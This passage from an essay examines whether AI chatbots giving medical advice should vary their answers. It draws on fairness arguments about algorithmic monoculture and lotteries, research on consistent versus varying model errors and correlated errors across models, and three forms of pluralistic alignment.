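In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made a related argument about hiring and lending. Suppose an employer's software rejects a qualified applicant because of a quirk in its training data. In their view, the arbitrariness alone doesn't wrong her, and she can still apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same software, the quirk shuts her out of a whole field. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They suggest keeping several models of similar accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision, so that no single quirk excludes a person everywhere.

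Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 posts, ten will miss out whether or not the firms share a ranking, because a firm that loses its first choice hires the next person on its list. They accept that this depends on scarcity. Every film jury could give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably leave more actors with nothing. They leave medicine to future work.

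Like the film prizes, good advice doesn't run out, so the number of patients who get bad advice isn't fixed, and a shared error can mislead all of them. Creel and Hellman's worry therefore applies to advice too. If the woman's chatbot and the software that two doctors consult all run on the same model, she can get the same wrong answer from all three. Their remedy is harder to apply to advice, because an applicant who gets nine rejections and one offer has a job, but a patient who gets nine bad answers and one good one doesn't know which to believe.

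Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case for chance on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. On this theory, a person has a *claim* to a good when fairness requires giving it to her. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always choosing the first patient overrides the second's claim, which is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives the loser at least a chance at the kidney, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction".

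The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if the chances were 99% and 1%, it would be very unfair for the second patient to win. Jain and colleagues therefore also consider giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and filling the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off. In one simulation, allocating half the places by lottery reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it also reduced by over 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

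Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument because a court must judge each defendant on his own case, without comparing him to others. The same reasoning excludes most advice. The woman can get a good answer without anyone else having to go without one, so there are no unmet claims to acknowledge by holding a lottery.

The exception is advice that affects who gets something scarce. If a chatbot told 100,000 people to seek an urgent brain scan and clinics had 20,000 appointments, a lottery among similar patients might be fair. But the ordinary variation in the chatbot's answers wouldn't be an adequate substitute for that lottery. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute because nothing ensures that its results match people's claims to the scarce resource. The odds of getting a particular answer from a chatbot depend on its training and temperature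 setting, and nobody chose those odds to be fair either.

They also argue that always following an uncertain prediction treats it as certain and repeats its mistakes on the same people. This applies to advice too, since telling everyone to "restart" can hide how close the decision was. But an adviser can describe both courses and the doubt between them in one answer, while a transplant service has to give a kidney to one patient.

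Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more compelling, that uniformity can stop people from learning. They imagine a long series of people who choose between two options, each taking whichever has worked better so far. If they all share the same information, an early run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option for good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough series, separate groups that don't share information with each other are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. If every patient like this woman restarted, doctors would learn little about waiting. But people learn nothing from random advice unless someone records who received which answer and what happened next, which a clinical trial does with the patients' consent.

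### A thousand patients and two kinds of error

Suppose 1,000 patients bring ten types of question to a chatbot, with 100 patients for each type, and every question has one right and one wrong answer. A *fixed* system is always wrong on three of the ten types. A *varying* system has a 30% chance of being wrong each time, whatever the question. Both have an average error rate of 30%:

| | Fixed system | Varying system |
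|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if each patient asks once | 300 | About 300 |
| Who gets them | Every patient with one of three types of question | About 30 of the 100 patients with each type |
| Wrongly advised patients who see a different answer if they ask again | 0 | About 210 of 300 |
| Correctly advised patients who see a different answer if they ask again | 0 | About 210 of 700 |
| Patients with the wrong answer after a majority vote of five | 300 | About 163 |

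A second query to the varying system gives 420 patients a warning, while the fixed system gives none. Half of those 420 patients had the right answer the first time, but they can't tell that from the warning.

The difference grows if each patient asks five separate questions of the same type. The fixed system gives the same 300 people wrong answers all five times and gives the other 700 none. Those 300 resemble the applicant whom every employer rejects. The varying system gives about 832 people at least one wrong answer, but only two or three people get five. The varying system is worse if a single mistake can kill, while the fixed system is worse if people can recover from one mistake but not from a series.

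Real models make both kinds of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 further samples. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors on trivia and science questions but about as many self-consistent ones. Checking a model's answers for disagreement detected the self-consistent errors about as well as guessing, or worse. These models are now old and mostly small, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, better models will come to resemble the fixed system, and asking again will reveal a smaller share of their mistakes.

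An error that is the same for everyone is easier to correct once someone finds it. A company with an answer key needs to ask the AI each question only once to check its answers, and can then contact everyone who asked a question it got wrong. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when results depend directly on a single algorithm. This doesn't help with the woman's question, because it has no answer key.

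She could ask a different model instead. When a 14-billion-parameter model kept repeating an error, Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But when Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two results are compatible, because a second model may often avoid the first one's mistake but tend to make the same mistake when it is wrong.

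A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote included several weak models, so it doesn't show that comparing two strong ones is useless. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If medical advice is similar, a second doctor would give the woman a more independent opinion than a second chatbot would.

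### Three forms of pluralism

A system can respect disagreement without giving people different recommendations at random. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic, that is, to serve people with different values and views.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for advice, because models often advise confidently but inconsistently. A chatbot could also set out the whole range and then say which course it favours and why, as an expert witness must, although Sorensen and colleagues contrast Overton pluralism with picking just one reasonable answer. Chandak and colleagues' models came close to doing both, mentioning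 on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally, before recommending one course. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives, which an earlier system did by combining the output of several models.

Deciding which answers belong in the range is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The second test is too loose for medicine, where many people may believe something that no competent doctor would. The researchers also warn of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

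*Steerable pluralism* means adapting the answer to particular values or a particular perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalising a model to one user's values in this category. If the woman wrote that she feared another bleed more than a stroke, the chatbot might recommend waiting, and it should recommend the same to anyone else with her history and fears. Each patient would get one recommendation, and the chatbot could explain why two patients' recommendations differed. Developers would have to make sure that it adapted to her values without changing its account of the evidence to please her. Chandak and colleagues think that current models have a limited capacity for this kind of steering.

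*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of cardiologists would restart the drug, the chatbot would recommend restarting in 60% of conversations. This is the only one of the three forms that requires deliberate variation. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for uses such as simulating surveys, and add that its randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour. The woman's answer would still be arbitrary, even if the odds matched the profession's exactly. If someone surveyed the cardiologists, the chatbot could instead tell every patient that about six in ten would restart, and then give its own recommendation.
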